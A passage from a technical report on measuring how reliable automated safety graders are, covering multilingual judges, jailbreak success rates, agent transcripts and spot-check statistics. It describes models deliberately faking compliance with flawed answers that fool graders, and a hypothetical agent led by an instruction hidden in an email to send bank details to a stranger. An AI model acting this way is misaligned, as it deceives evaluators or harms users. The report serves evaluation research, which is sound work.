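Much of the disagreement about advice seems to come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of the advice replies unsafe and explained that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. If Haiku had called 79% of the replies unsafe and the other five judges had called every reply safe, pairs of judges would have agreed about 74% of the time, which matches the observed rate. Haiku's policy is defensible, but the rubric has to specify whether advice in regulated fields is harmful in itself or only when it is wrong or lacks a warning. Until it does, changing the judge can greatly change the harm rate.

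Judges also have trouble detecting what a reply leaves out. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that when a reply gave a predicted credit score or a hiring decision in one sentence with no disclaimer, the verdict often didn't mention that the disclaimer was missing. In one case, Gemini rated an English reply safe and its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a disclaimer, although the English reply had none either.

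The better results on violence need some caution because most of those replies were refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to recognise. They are weaker evidence of how judges handle a long reply that partly helps with a violent plan. The study also had no human labels, so it could not identify cases where judges were consistently wrong.

### Ten languages

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries compared an AI judge with human annotators in ten languages. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts from English and collected replies from two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, and people who knew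 the language checked its verdicts.

| Language | Judge and human disagreed |
|---|---|
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The reply explained what the test would need, mentioned legal and ethical considerations, and recommended professional advice. The judge accepted it because it was factual and included a warning. The human annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to endorse the test. (This is a borderline case, and another person might have sided with the judge.)

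The Cantonese annotators found that the judge didn't account for regional context and treated some information as private because it looked private, although it was deliberately public. The judge also tended to accept replies that encouraged wrongdoing as long as they gave no detailed steps.

A lack of training data in a language can't fully explain the disagreement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a short account of the exercise, highlights Telugu and Farsi, for which less training data may be available. But disagreement was highest in Japanese, and Kiswahili had one of the lowest rates.

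The languages are not fully comparable either. Jailbreaking prompts produced the most disagreements in every non-English language that included them, but the Cantonese set had no such prompts. Different people graded each language, and some languages had few annotators and little cross-checking. Stricter annotators could account for part of the 18.9% for Japanese, so we can't treat that figure as the judge's error rate.

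If the judge misses more harm in one language than in another, it will distort any comparison between them. Suppose 20 of every 100 replies are harmful in both English and Telugu, and the judge misses 4 of those 20 in English and 15 in Telugu. The reported harm rates will be 16% and 5%, so Telugu will look more than three times as safe.

Vij and colleagues recommend testing different judge models, prompt languages and wordings, and having the system send borderline cases to people. The only check the exercise tried was using human annotators who know the language and the local law, and they revealed the problem.

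### Random inconsistency and shared bias

Testers can reduce some grading errors, but not all, by running the judge again. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their safety comparisons with the judges at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to make a model give the same answer each time. GPT-4 Turbo still changed 5.7% of its votes, partly because the computers running it process requests in varying batches. This introduces tiny numerical differences, which can change the answer when the judge rates two replies almost equally safe. The changes mostly cancelled out, and no system's win rate moved by more than 0.6 points.

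Suppose two judges both wrongly flag 6% of harmless outputs. The first makes its errors at random, so every harmless output has a 6% chance of being flagged on each run. The second always flags the same 6%, perhaps because they are stories about crime. If testers run each judge five times and take the majority verdict, the first judge's false-alarm rate falls to about 0.2%, but the second's stays at 6%.

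Running each judge twice is enough to tell them apart. When rerun, the first judge will pass 94% of the harmless outputs it flagged before, while the second judge will flag all of its own again. Someone who looked only at consistency would choose the second judge, even though repetition can remove only the first judge's errors.

Many real errors fall between these extremes, and taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make these errors more likely. If a judge has a 70% chance of flagging a particular harmless output, a majority of five runs will flag it 84% of the time.

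Using several different models helps when their biases point in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built one such panel from Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. It was generally less sensitive to irrelevant wording than the individual judges and agreed with people about as well as the best of them, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected it. Apologies probably still mattered because all three judges, when tested separately, favoured the apologetic system, by 1, 4 and 6 points, so their biases could not cancel out. Order probably still mattered because two judges favoured the first reply and one favoured the second, which gave the first reply a majority.

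### When an error changes a ranking

A grader that makes errors at the same rates on two systems still ranks them correctly, but it shrinks the gap between them. The reported gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the grader's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. On the original replies, HarmBench's classifier had a sensitivity of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 22%, so a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 6.6 points.

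The order can change when the systems write in different styles. Suppose system A writes plainly and 20% of its outputs are harmful, while system B writes in a narrative style and 30% are harmful. The table applies the error rates from the storytelling test to this example.

| Classifier | Reported for A (true rate 20%) | Reported for B (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 35% | 29% |
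| ShieldGemma | 18% | 12% |
| WildGuard | 29% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29% | 42% |

Two of the four classifiers would rate the more harmful system as safer. WildGuard would score the two systems nearly the same, and Llama Guard 3 would overstate the difference. With HarmBench's classifier, B's true harm rate would have to reach 42%, more than double A's, before the two systems looked equally harmful. These error rates come from small samples, so the table illustrates the size of the problem but doesn't predict how the classifiers would perform on other data.

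Testers often check a ranking by regrading every response with a second judge. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of harms in Bengali, did this for 15,822 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 53.6% of them unsafe and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 50.0% unsafe, but the two judges ranked the tested models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge's peculiarities, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share, such as leniency towards models that apologise before they comply. To detect a shared bias, people have to label outputs from each tested model and compare the judge's misses and false alarms across models.

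## Errors on attacked models and on AI agents

Testers often measure a model's safety by attacking it, rewording dangerous requests to get past its safeguards. They report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack produced a harmful reply, and an automated grader usually decides which replies are harmful. A grader that agreed well with people on ordinary replies can do much worse on replies to attacks. Attacks can make a model produce garbled text, half-refusals and answers to a different question, and the grader's validation set may have contained none of these. Many attacks also repeat until the grader flags a reply, so the success rate counts harmless replies flagged by mistake along with harmful ones.

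### How repeated tries collect false alarms

Suppose a model always answers a certain dangerous request harmlessly, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. A tester who tries once has a 1% chance of recording a false "success". If the tester tries 100 times and counts the attack as successful when the grader flags any reply, the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

provided the grader's errors are independent. Over many such requests, the tester would report a success rate of 63% against a model that never complied. Some attacks make as many as 10,000 tries per request. At that number, a grader that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce the same 63%.

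Replies to the same request resemble one another, so in practice false alarms cluster on certain requests, and the reported rate is lower than it would be if false alarms were spread evenly. If all the false alarms came from the 5% of requests whose replies the grader most often misjudges, the false success rate couldn't exceed 5%.

Trying repeatedly is a fair test because a real attacker can also ask again. If a model complies 1% of the time, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. But the grader's count can be the same whether or not the model complied. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rule for combining tries as part of what a success rate measures, so a rate based on 100 tries can't be compared with a rate based on one.

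They also distinguish between using one grader to pick the most harmful-looking reply and another to judge it, and using the same grader for both. A grader that does both confirms all its own false alarms. In the example, an independent second grader with a 1% false-alarm rate would reduce the false success rate from 63% to 0.6%. If the second grader repeated 60% of the first one's mistakes, the rate would fall only to 38%.

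Some attacks use a grader's score as feedback and keep changing the request to raise it. The resulting reply may be more harmful, or it may score higher only because of a weakness in the grader.

### Near-chance accuracy on flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026, tested how well graders handle replies from attacked models. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models (two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B). They used five methods, ranging from sending the request unchanged to automated searches guided by a grader. People labelled 6,642 replies on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful, which made 1,437 replies harmful and 5,205 harmless.

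The researchers then drew a subset of 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and attack. They gave it to four open graders: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The graders' average accuracy was in the mid-50s, where guessing would score 50%. When the researchers sent the requests unchanged, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama's replies and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

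Changing the score needed for a flag didn't help. If a grader's scores are informative, a random harmful reply should usually score higher than a random harmless one. When JailJudge graded Llama's replies, this happened 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers estimated how such errors affect attack success rates by multiplying each rate by the grader's precision. Several rates fell considerably. In one comparison, an attack that relies on very many tries had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate.

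That reversal is plausible, since many tries produce many false alarms, but the correction is rough. Precision is the chance that a single flagged reply is harmful. If an attack produces ten flagged replies to one request, the chance that at least one is harmful may be much higher, so multiplying by precision can understate the success of attacks that produce many flags. The correction also leaves out harmful replies that the grader missed.

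### Testing the "coin flip" claim

The researchers concluded that graders do little better than chance on replies from attacked models. But people labelled only replies that another grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because most replies from attacked models are refusals or irrelevant text and labelling them all would have used up the budget.

This filter makes the test unusually hard. StrongREJECT flagged every reply in the balanced subset, so it would score exactly 50% there, no matter how well it performs on attacked replies in general. Graders with similar weaknesses will also score near 50%.

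Suppose two graders each catch 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. On a balanced random sample, each would be right 92.5% of the time. If the first grader checks 10,000 replies, 1,000 of them harmful, it will flag 900 harmful replies and 450 harmless ones. If the second grader also wrongly flags 360 of those 450, it will be right on only 20% of them. Its accuracy on a balanced sample of the replies the first grader flagged will be about 55%.

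The near-chance figure measures how well graders separate harmful from harmless replies that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, not how accurate they are on attacked replies in general. This filter also removed the harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed, so the data can't show how many there were or whether the other graders would have caught them.

StrongREJECT's own precision is a more reliable result. Of the 6,642 replies it flagged, people judged only 1,437 harmful, so nearly four in five of its flags were wrong. The filter doesn't distort this figure, because attack success rates are calculated from flagged replies. But the figure does depend on the mix of models and attacks in the sample.

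Careless labelling probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of the labellers' harmful-or-harmless decisions. But the labellers scored only whether the model complied, so a computer virus that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. If the definition required working instructions, fewer than 1,437 replies would count as harmful and StrongREJECT's precision would be even lower.

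Graders agree with people more often in tests on less selective samples. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on 400 replies from attacked models, including refusals. HarmBench's classifier, one of the four near-chance graders in the earlier test, agreed with people on 88.3% of the replies. The best grader, JADES, agreed on 92.3%. JADES breaks each request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers them.

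Refusals make a test easier, so Mu also used 330 replies from a dataset that already excluded refusals. People called 73 of these replies harmful, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time. JADES was right on 95.2%, and JailbreakBench's grader, which makes one overall judgment, was right on 85.5%. These results are well above chance, but the attacked models were old, and each dataset came from the developers of one of the six graders.

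*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that most of its grader's errors were misses. GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and the grader flagged a reply only if it passed all three thresholds. People labelled 600 attempts, including many that the grader had not flagged. The grader agreed with them on 89.0%. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, implying about eight false alarms and 58 misses.

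The 89.0% is somewhat inflated, because the team rechecked only cases where the grader and the first human label disagreed, which could only raise the agreement rate. The sample also contained a deliberately large share of flagged replies, so the miss rate could differ in a full run of attacks.

General-purpose models can miss even more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared graders on 596 human-labelled replies from the set HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier. That classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, while three LLM judges caught between 6% and 65%. For every 100 harmful replies, the classifier flagged about 117 replies in total and the weakest judge flagged about 7. The same attack could look very effective or almost useless, depending on which of the two a tester used.

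### Panels that agree and are wrong

A natural response to an unreliable grader is to add others and trust the cases where they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with a concordance score. If p is the share of judges that flag a reply, the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, about 0.19 for a three-to-one split, and 0 for an even split. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either.

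The judges tended to make mistakes on the same replies. Three of them were right on 51–59% of the replies in the balanced sample, but on only 17–30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy on both sets would have been about the same. Some of this overlap probably comes from how the sample was filtered, because every harmless reply in it had already misled one grader.

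Agreement between judges is still useful for deciding which replies people should read. When judges disagree about a reply, at least one of them is wrong. They can also all make the same mistake, so people need to read some of the replies they agree on too.

### Requiring several flags

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first. In that study, a reply flagged by StrongREJECT had about a 22% chance of being harmful. If flagged replies were independent, the chance that at least one of five was harmful would be 70%, and reaching 95% would take 13. But if a grader misunderstands a request, it may wrongly flag every reply to it, and more flags for that request would add little evidence.

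The required number of flags must also rise with the number of tries. The table shows how often a request would count as a successful attack if every reply were harmless and the grader had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one.

| Tries per request | At least 1 flag | At least 3 flags | At least 5 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 8% | 0.3% |
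| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.7% | 97% |

Three flags are convincing after ten tries and nearly meaningless after a thousand.

A stricter rule, such as counting a request as a success only if at least three replies are flagged, also misses rare successes. Suppose a model complies with a request 1% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100 tries, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply but a 29% chance of three or more flags. For a harm where one success matters, such as usable instructions for a weapon, a person should read the flagged replies instead of discarding requests with fewer than three flags.

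Another remedy in the same preprint is to keep only requests whose replies are easy to grade. Keeping the 41 requests on which the graders did best raised average accuracy to 70%. That is still poor, and the resulting success rate no longer covers the other 59. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to grade than open violence without being less important.

### Harmful-sounding answers that don't work

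A reply can appear to comply fully but be useless to a criminal, such as a realistic recipe with an invented ingredient. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would write such replies deliberately and whether graders would notice.

In the first experiment, more than 80 models received harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a flawed answer. The prompt included arguments and examples for each option. Some models often chose to pretend, while others, such as GPT-5, almost never did. Even closely related models differed, with Grok 3 mini pretending more often than Grok 3.

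In the second experiment, Panfilov and colleagues instructed the models to write answers that looked harmful but were safe and deliberately flawed. They gave the answers to eight graders, including HarmBench's classifier and a version of StrongREJECT that used GPT-5-mini. The fakes misled every grader, and more capable models generally wrote more convincing ones. The original Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attribute partly to its very high miss rate, since a grader that flags few answers overall will also flag few fakes.

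These experiments show a weakness in graders. They don't measure how often models fake answers in ordinary use, because the prompts either offered faking as an option or required it. Panfilov and colleagues cite anecdotal reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, though, of replies that looked compliant but were safe.

Fake answers can greatly inflate the measured harm rate if "harmful" means that a reply gives usable help. Suppose a model refuses 600 of 1,000 dangerous requests, fakes answers to 300 and gives real help with 100. If a grader flags 90% of the fake and real answers and none of the refusals, the measured harm rate will be 36%, although the true rate is 10%. If the developers then trained the model to fake answers instead of refusing, its measured harm rate would rise even though it gave no more real help.

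Human labellers may also mistake a fake harmful reply for a real one. Panfilov and colleagues say that non-experts can't check a chemical recipe written by a leading model. Timm and colleagues required a harmful reply to have enough technical detail for an expert to assess its accuracy, but their labellers were not subject experts and could still have labelled a detailed, consistent fake as harmful. Testers who want to measure real help need experts or an independent way to check the content. They can also report separate rates for replies that comply and replies that would work.

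Panfilov and colleagues also tried to detect faked answers from a model's internal activity. They recorded this activity while a model stated facts honestly or dishonestly, and fitted a linear probe (a simple classifier) to tell the two apart. To score a new reply, they applied the probe to each token and averaged the results. In three models with about 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged over 99% of the faked answers and fewer than 5% of ordinary harmless replies.

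To check that the probes were detecting deliberate errors, the researchers used maths problems rewritten around harmful topics, because the answers could be verified. The probes worked well on most of the larger models but poorly on the smaller ones. GPT-5 did about as well by reading the model's written reasoning and answer. The probes stopped working on models whose written reasoning didn't reflect how they reached their answers. They also require access to a model's internal activity, so outside testers can't use them on most commercial systems without the developer's help.

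### What a grader has to follow in an agent's transcript

An AI agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless on their own. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails, and one of them contains an instruction to send the user's bank details to a stranger. The agent copies the details at step 40, emails them at step 120, and finishes by reporting that the summary is ready. To catch this, a grader has to notice that the instruction didn't come from the user, recognise the details when they reappear 80 steps later, and disregard the reassuring final message.

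*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, notes that transcripts can run to hundreds of steps and that later steps depend on earlier ones. Its judge therefore assesses every step, deciding which part of the task the agent is attempting, whether that part is feasible, and whether the agent is making progress.

Grading each step can show where a run went wrong, but it also gives the grader more chances to err. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it has a 26% chance of flagging at least one step in a harmless 300-step run. Requiring evidence that several steps together caused a harm would reduce these false alarms.

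### The joint test in nine languages

The network of government institutes behind the earlier multilingual test of chat replies also tested judges on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. Still others were requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as posting a set of tweets when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

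Two judge models marked each transcript pass or fail, and people then did the same. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one judge disagreed with people on about 23% of transcripts on average (15% to 36% depending on the language) and the other on about 28% (23% to 41%). Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

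The judges were too lenient in most languages, though in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than people. They sometimes misunderstood the task. For example, one task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges considered it harmless. In other cases, the agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed the agent for carrying out part of the task, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. One judge recognised that an agent had started a malicious task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

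Leniency matters more than the disagreement rate alone suggests. Human graders marked about 54% of the first agent's runs as failures. If an automated judge missed 18 of those failures in every 100 runs and wrongly failed five runs that people had passed, it would disagree with people on 23% of runs and give a failure rate of about 41%.

Some of these disagreements are about failures other than harm. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by being unable to complete it, so a high failure rate could mean that the agent was dangerous, overcautious or incompetent.

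The annotators also had access to the judges' verdicts, which may have inflated the measured agreement between them. Seah and colleagues say the verdicts were available as a reference, although the organisers kept them off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing people. If annotators would have disagreed with a judge on 30% of transcripts but accepted its verdict on a fifth of those, the measured disagreement would be 24%.

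Judge errors don't explain all of the remaining disagreement, because people also interpret agent transcripts differently. Seah and colleagues suggest that if an agent sends a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, one annotator might accept this and another might not. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) measured such disagreement on 160 transcripts from a different test. Two people gave the same safe-or-unsafe label 80.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched individual people's labels 78.1% of the time. On the 128 transcripts where both people agreed, GPT-5.4 matched their shared label 85.2% of the time.

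So a disagreement rate of 23% may not be much worse than the rate between two people. The judges' leniency is the bigger concern, because errors in one direction don't cancel out. UK AISI concludes that judges can give an indication of an agent's safety but can't yet reliably replace people. The test comes from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, which first appeared in July 2025, so newer judges may do better.

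### Narrower questions and checks of the environment

Automated judges are more accurate at identifying what an agent did than at deciding whether its conduct was safe. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), two researchers labelled 50 tasks from the raw transcripts and settled their differences without consulting the judge's labels. The judge was 98% accurate on whether the agent had carried out, approved, refused or ignored a request, 96% accurate on whether another agent had asked directly, and 92% accurate on whether a favour was requested or volunteered. With only 50 tasks, a measured accuracy of 98% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90%.

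Testers can also give the judge information they already have. In the joint test, the judges had to work out whether each task was malicious, although the testers knew the answer. France's institute wrote a version of the prompt that left this question out, but ran it only as a proof of concept, which doesn't show how many mistakes the change would prevent.

A judge can also use a before-and-after check of the environment. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives its judge a record of what changed in the database. In its validation study, three experts received the same record and labelled 100 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. They looked for unexpected changes, traced each one to its cause in the transcript, and decided whether it broke the rules of the task. The record gives a grader specific evidence to look for, but the grader still has to interpret the transcript.

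Some outcomes can be measured without a judge. In 50 of the 300 tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a program determines whether a malicious pop-up deceived the agent by checking whether the agent clicked inside it. For the other 250, GPT-4o judges the full transcript, using notes on what would be harmful in each task.

Technical failures and incorrect use of tools were common in the joint test, where about 30% of the harmless English tasks failed during execution. Checks of the environment don't detect failed attempts. If an agent tries to transfer stolen money but the payment tool crashes, the account balances will be the same as if it had refused, so a grader has to check the agent's attempted actions as well as the final state. If the agent tried to make the transfer, testers can repair the tool and run the task again to see whether it would succeed.

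## How to draw and repeat a spot-check of an automated grader

A grader's error rates change with the outputs it scores, so testers can't rely on the rates reported in a published validation study. They have to measure the rates themselves by having people re-grade a sample of the outputs the grader scored in their own test, and what they can learn from the sample depends on how they draw it.

### Before anyone grades

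Testers should first write down which outputs the check covers, how they define the harm and how they will use the grader. A team that uses the grader as a filter mainly needs to know how many harmful outputs it misses. A team that reports a harm rate also needs to know how many harmless outputs the grader wrongly flags, and a team that compares two systems needs a separate sample from each. Testers also have to keep the grader's model version, prompt, rubric and threshold the same, because the results apply only to that combination.

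Next, they draw one random sample from the flagged outputs to measure precision and another from the unflagged outputs to find misses. They shuffle both samples into a single list and remove the grader's verdicts and explanations, because people who see a flag tend to accept it.

Two people then label every output independently, and an adjudicator settles their disagreements. The second labeller matters a lot because misses are so rare. If one person working alone wrongly calls 1% of harmless outputs harmful, 300 unflagged outputs will produce about three apparent misses even when the grader has missed nothing. Having a colleague recheck only those three would correct those mistakes but wouldn't catch any harmful output that the first person overlooked.

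Finally, the testers weight the results back to the whole collection and record the cause of each error.

### A worked example

Suppose a grader has scored 10,000 outputs and flagged 600 of them. People check 150 of the flagged outputs and 300 of the others.

| | All outputs | Checked | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 150 | 78 (52%) | 312 |
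| Not flagged | 9,400 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 94 |
| Total | 10,000 | 450 | 81 | 406 |

The last column multiplies the harmful share of each sample by the size of its group. The estimated harm rate is 406 out of 10,000, or about 4.1%, compared with the 6% the grader flagged. The grader caught about 312 of the 406 harmful outputs, so its sensitivity is about 77%. It also flagged about 288 of the 9,594 harmless outputs, a false-alarm rate of 3%.

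Without the weighting, the results would be very different. People found 81 harmful outputs among the 450 they checked, which would give a harm rate of 18%. The grader had flagged 78 of those 81, which would give a sensitivity of 96%. Both figures are wrong because people checked one in four of the flagged outputs but only about one in 31 of the rest, so each confirmed flag represents four outputs and each miss represents about 31.

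Checking only the flagged outputs would give a harm rate of 3.1%, no matter how many harmful outputs the grader had missed. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It can also mislead developers who are trying to improve a grader. Suppose they raise the threshold so that the grader flags only 300 outputs, 240 of them harmful. Precision rises from 52% to 80%, but sensitivity falls from 77% to 59%, and developers who read only flagged outputs won't notice the fall.

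The estimate of 94 missed harms is very rough. Finding three harmful outputs in 300 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with from about 20 to about 270 in the whole unflagged group. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 94%. The estimate for the flagged group is much more precise, since finding 78 harmful outputs in 150 puts that group's total between about 270 and 350.

### Recording the causes of errors

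A spot-check is more useful to developers if it records the kinds of errors as well as their number. In *DART* (2026), two people checked a language model's verdicts on 200 cases. The model's task was to find explanations that amplified a harm, and it had flagged 97 cases and passed 103. It wrongly flagged 15, often because the explanation mentioned a demographic group or discussed the context in neutral terms. It also missed 20 harmful cases, including some with no openly harmful language. Developers might reduce the wrong flags by adding neutral examples to the rubric, and the misses by adding subtly harmful ones.

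The check also compared severity ratings for the cases that people called harmful. The model gave the same severity level as people 68.6% of the time and was within one level 92.2% of the time. Its most common mistake was to call a moderate case severe, so a count of only the cases it rated severe would probably have been too high.

For each error, testers can note whether the grader misread the output, lacked some context, or applied a rubric that didn't cover the case. Sometimes the adjudicator decides that the grader was right and the people were wrong. If the developers then revise the grader, they need to test it on new outputs, because they fitted the revision to the mistakes in the old sample.

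### How many outputs to check

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the formula for the uncertainty of an estimate built from separate groups. They measure how often a model answers correctly, but the same formula works for harm rates. For each group, calculate roughly

(group's share of all outputs)² × (1 − fraction of the group checked) × p × (1 − p) / number checked,

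where p is the harmful share of the group. The sum over the groups is the variance of the estimated harm rate, and its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The table applies this to different ways of spending the 450 checks in the example.

| How people choose 450 outputs | Standard error of the harm rate |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the flags | 0.91 points |
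| In proportion to group size (27 flagged, 423 unflagged) | 0.72 points |
| Equally (225 and 225) | 0.64 points |
| As in the example (150 and 300) | 0.57 points |

People would have to check about 1,060 outputs to match the last row by random sampling alone. The best possible split, about 110 flagged and 340 unflagged, would only reduce the standard error to 0.56 points, so testers don't need to get the split exactly right.

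The best split depends on the data. Choi and colleagues simulated checks of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, sampling in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points, compared with 4.56 for equal samples. The groups were very uneven in size, so equal sampling put many checks into tiny groups. In the harm example, the smaller group should get far more than its proportional share of checks, because about half of its outputs are harmful, which makes its outcomes the hardest to predict.

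Testers who mainly care about misses should put more of the checks into the unflagged group. If they made 1,200 checks there instead of 300 and found 12 misses, the range for missed harms would narrow from 20–270 to about 50–165.

A spot-check that finds no misses, like a test that produces no harmful outputs, can't rule out a low rate of harm. If reviewers check 300 unflagged outputs and find none harmful, the harmful share of the unflagged group could still be as high as about 1%, or roughly 94 of 9,400 outputs. If they check 1,000 and find none, it could still be about 0.3%, or 28 outputs. As a rule of thumb, when no misses are found, the upper limit on the harmful share is 3 divided by the number of outputs checked.

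### When to check some outputs more heavily

A grader that returns a score as well as a verdict helps testers guess where its mistakes are. If it flags everything above 0.5, an output that scored 0.45 is more likely to be a miss than one that scored 0.01, so checking more of the outputs just below the threshold should find more misses for the same effort.

In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) work out how likely each output should be to go to a more expensive rater, such as a person. That chance should be proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on the output. If the score g is a well-calibrated probability of harm, this square root is √(g × (1 − g)). It equals 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.1 for a score of 0.01, so people should check outputs with the first score about five times as often. Above a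 certain level of uncertainty, every output goes to the expensive rater. Every other output keeps some chance of selection, and weighting each checked output by the inverse of its chance keeps the estimate unbiased.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of five points, their method needed only about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone would have required. Most of that saving came from combining cheap and expensive labels. Choosing the uncertain cases to check helped only a little more than checking all cases at the same rate, both here and on a question-answering dataset with human labels. It helped more on a subset of the easiest and hardest comparisons, where the grader's uncertainty varied more.

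These savings may not carry over to harm measurement. The expensive labels in the Chatbot Arena test came from a larger language model, not from people. The researchers had also set their sampling rules using data from other model comparisons, and the gains were smaller when they had to label 200 examples first to set the rules. A team checking a grader for the first time would also have to label examples first, so a fixed sampling rate for each group is a sensible place to start.

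Sampling borderline scores heavily is also risky when a grader makes confident mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,400 unflagged outputs have borderline scores, and people spend 200 of their 300 checks on those. If they find nothing harmful in the other 100 checks, there could still be about 250 missed harms among the 8,400 outputs that the grader passed confidently. A reply that apologises and then complies could easily be among those 8,400.

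Languages and categories also need larger samples because a random sample may contain too few outputs from the rare ones. If 2% of the unflagged outputs are in Telugu, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them, too few to reveal even a very high miss rate. Testers who plan to report a separate rate for Telugu, or who suspect that the grader does worse in it, should sample it as its own group and weight it back to 2% when calculating the overall rate. Very small groups aren't worth separating, and Choi and colleagues merged neighbouring groups until each had at least 25 outputs.

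### How good is good enough

Many teams accept any grader that reaches a minimum kappa, such as 0.6, but two graders with the same kappa can miss very different shares of the harmful outputs. The grader in the example has a kappa of 0.60 after weighting and flags 77% of the harmful outputs. A second grader that flagged only 250 of the same 10,000 outputs, 200 of them harmful, would also have a kappa of 0.60, but it would flag just 49% of the harmful outputs. A team that wanted a filter would have good reason to reject the second grader, even though it meets the threshold.

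A fixed threshold also ignores the task's difficulty. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that researchers have no established criterion for whether, for example, an F1 score of 0.6 is high enough (F1 combines precision and sensitivity).

A spot-check can compare the grader with people, who don't always agree with each other. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which at least three people relabel a fresh sample every week. The team scores the grader and each person with the same measure, and the grader has to stay within a range set by the average and spread of the people's scores. When a sample is unusually hard, people disagree more and the range widens, so the grader isn't penalised for cases that people also find hard.

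Careless labelling also widens the range of human disagreement. If the checkers are tired and start to disagree at random, a worse grader will pass. Testers therefore need a minimum level of human agreement before they use people as the standard.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turn the comparison with people into a statistical test. It asks whether a language model is at least as good a substitute for a human annotator as the cost savings justify. The procedure has six steps:

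1. At least three people label the same random sample of outputs. Calderon and colleagues found 50 to 100 sufficient in most cases.
2. Leave out one person. For each output, calculate how often the model's label matches the remaining people's labels, and how often the excluded person's label does.
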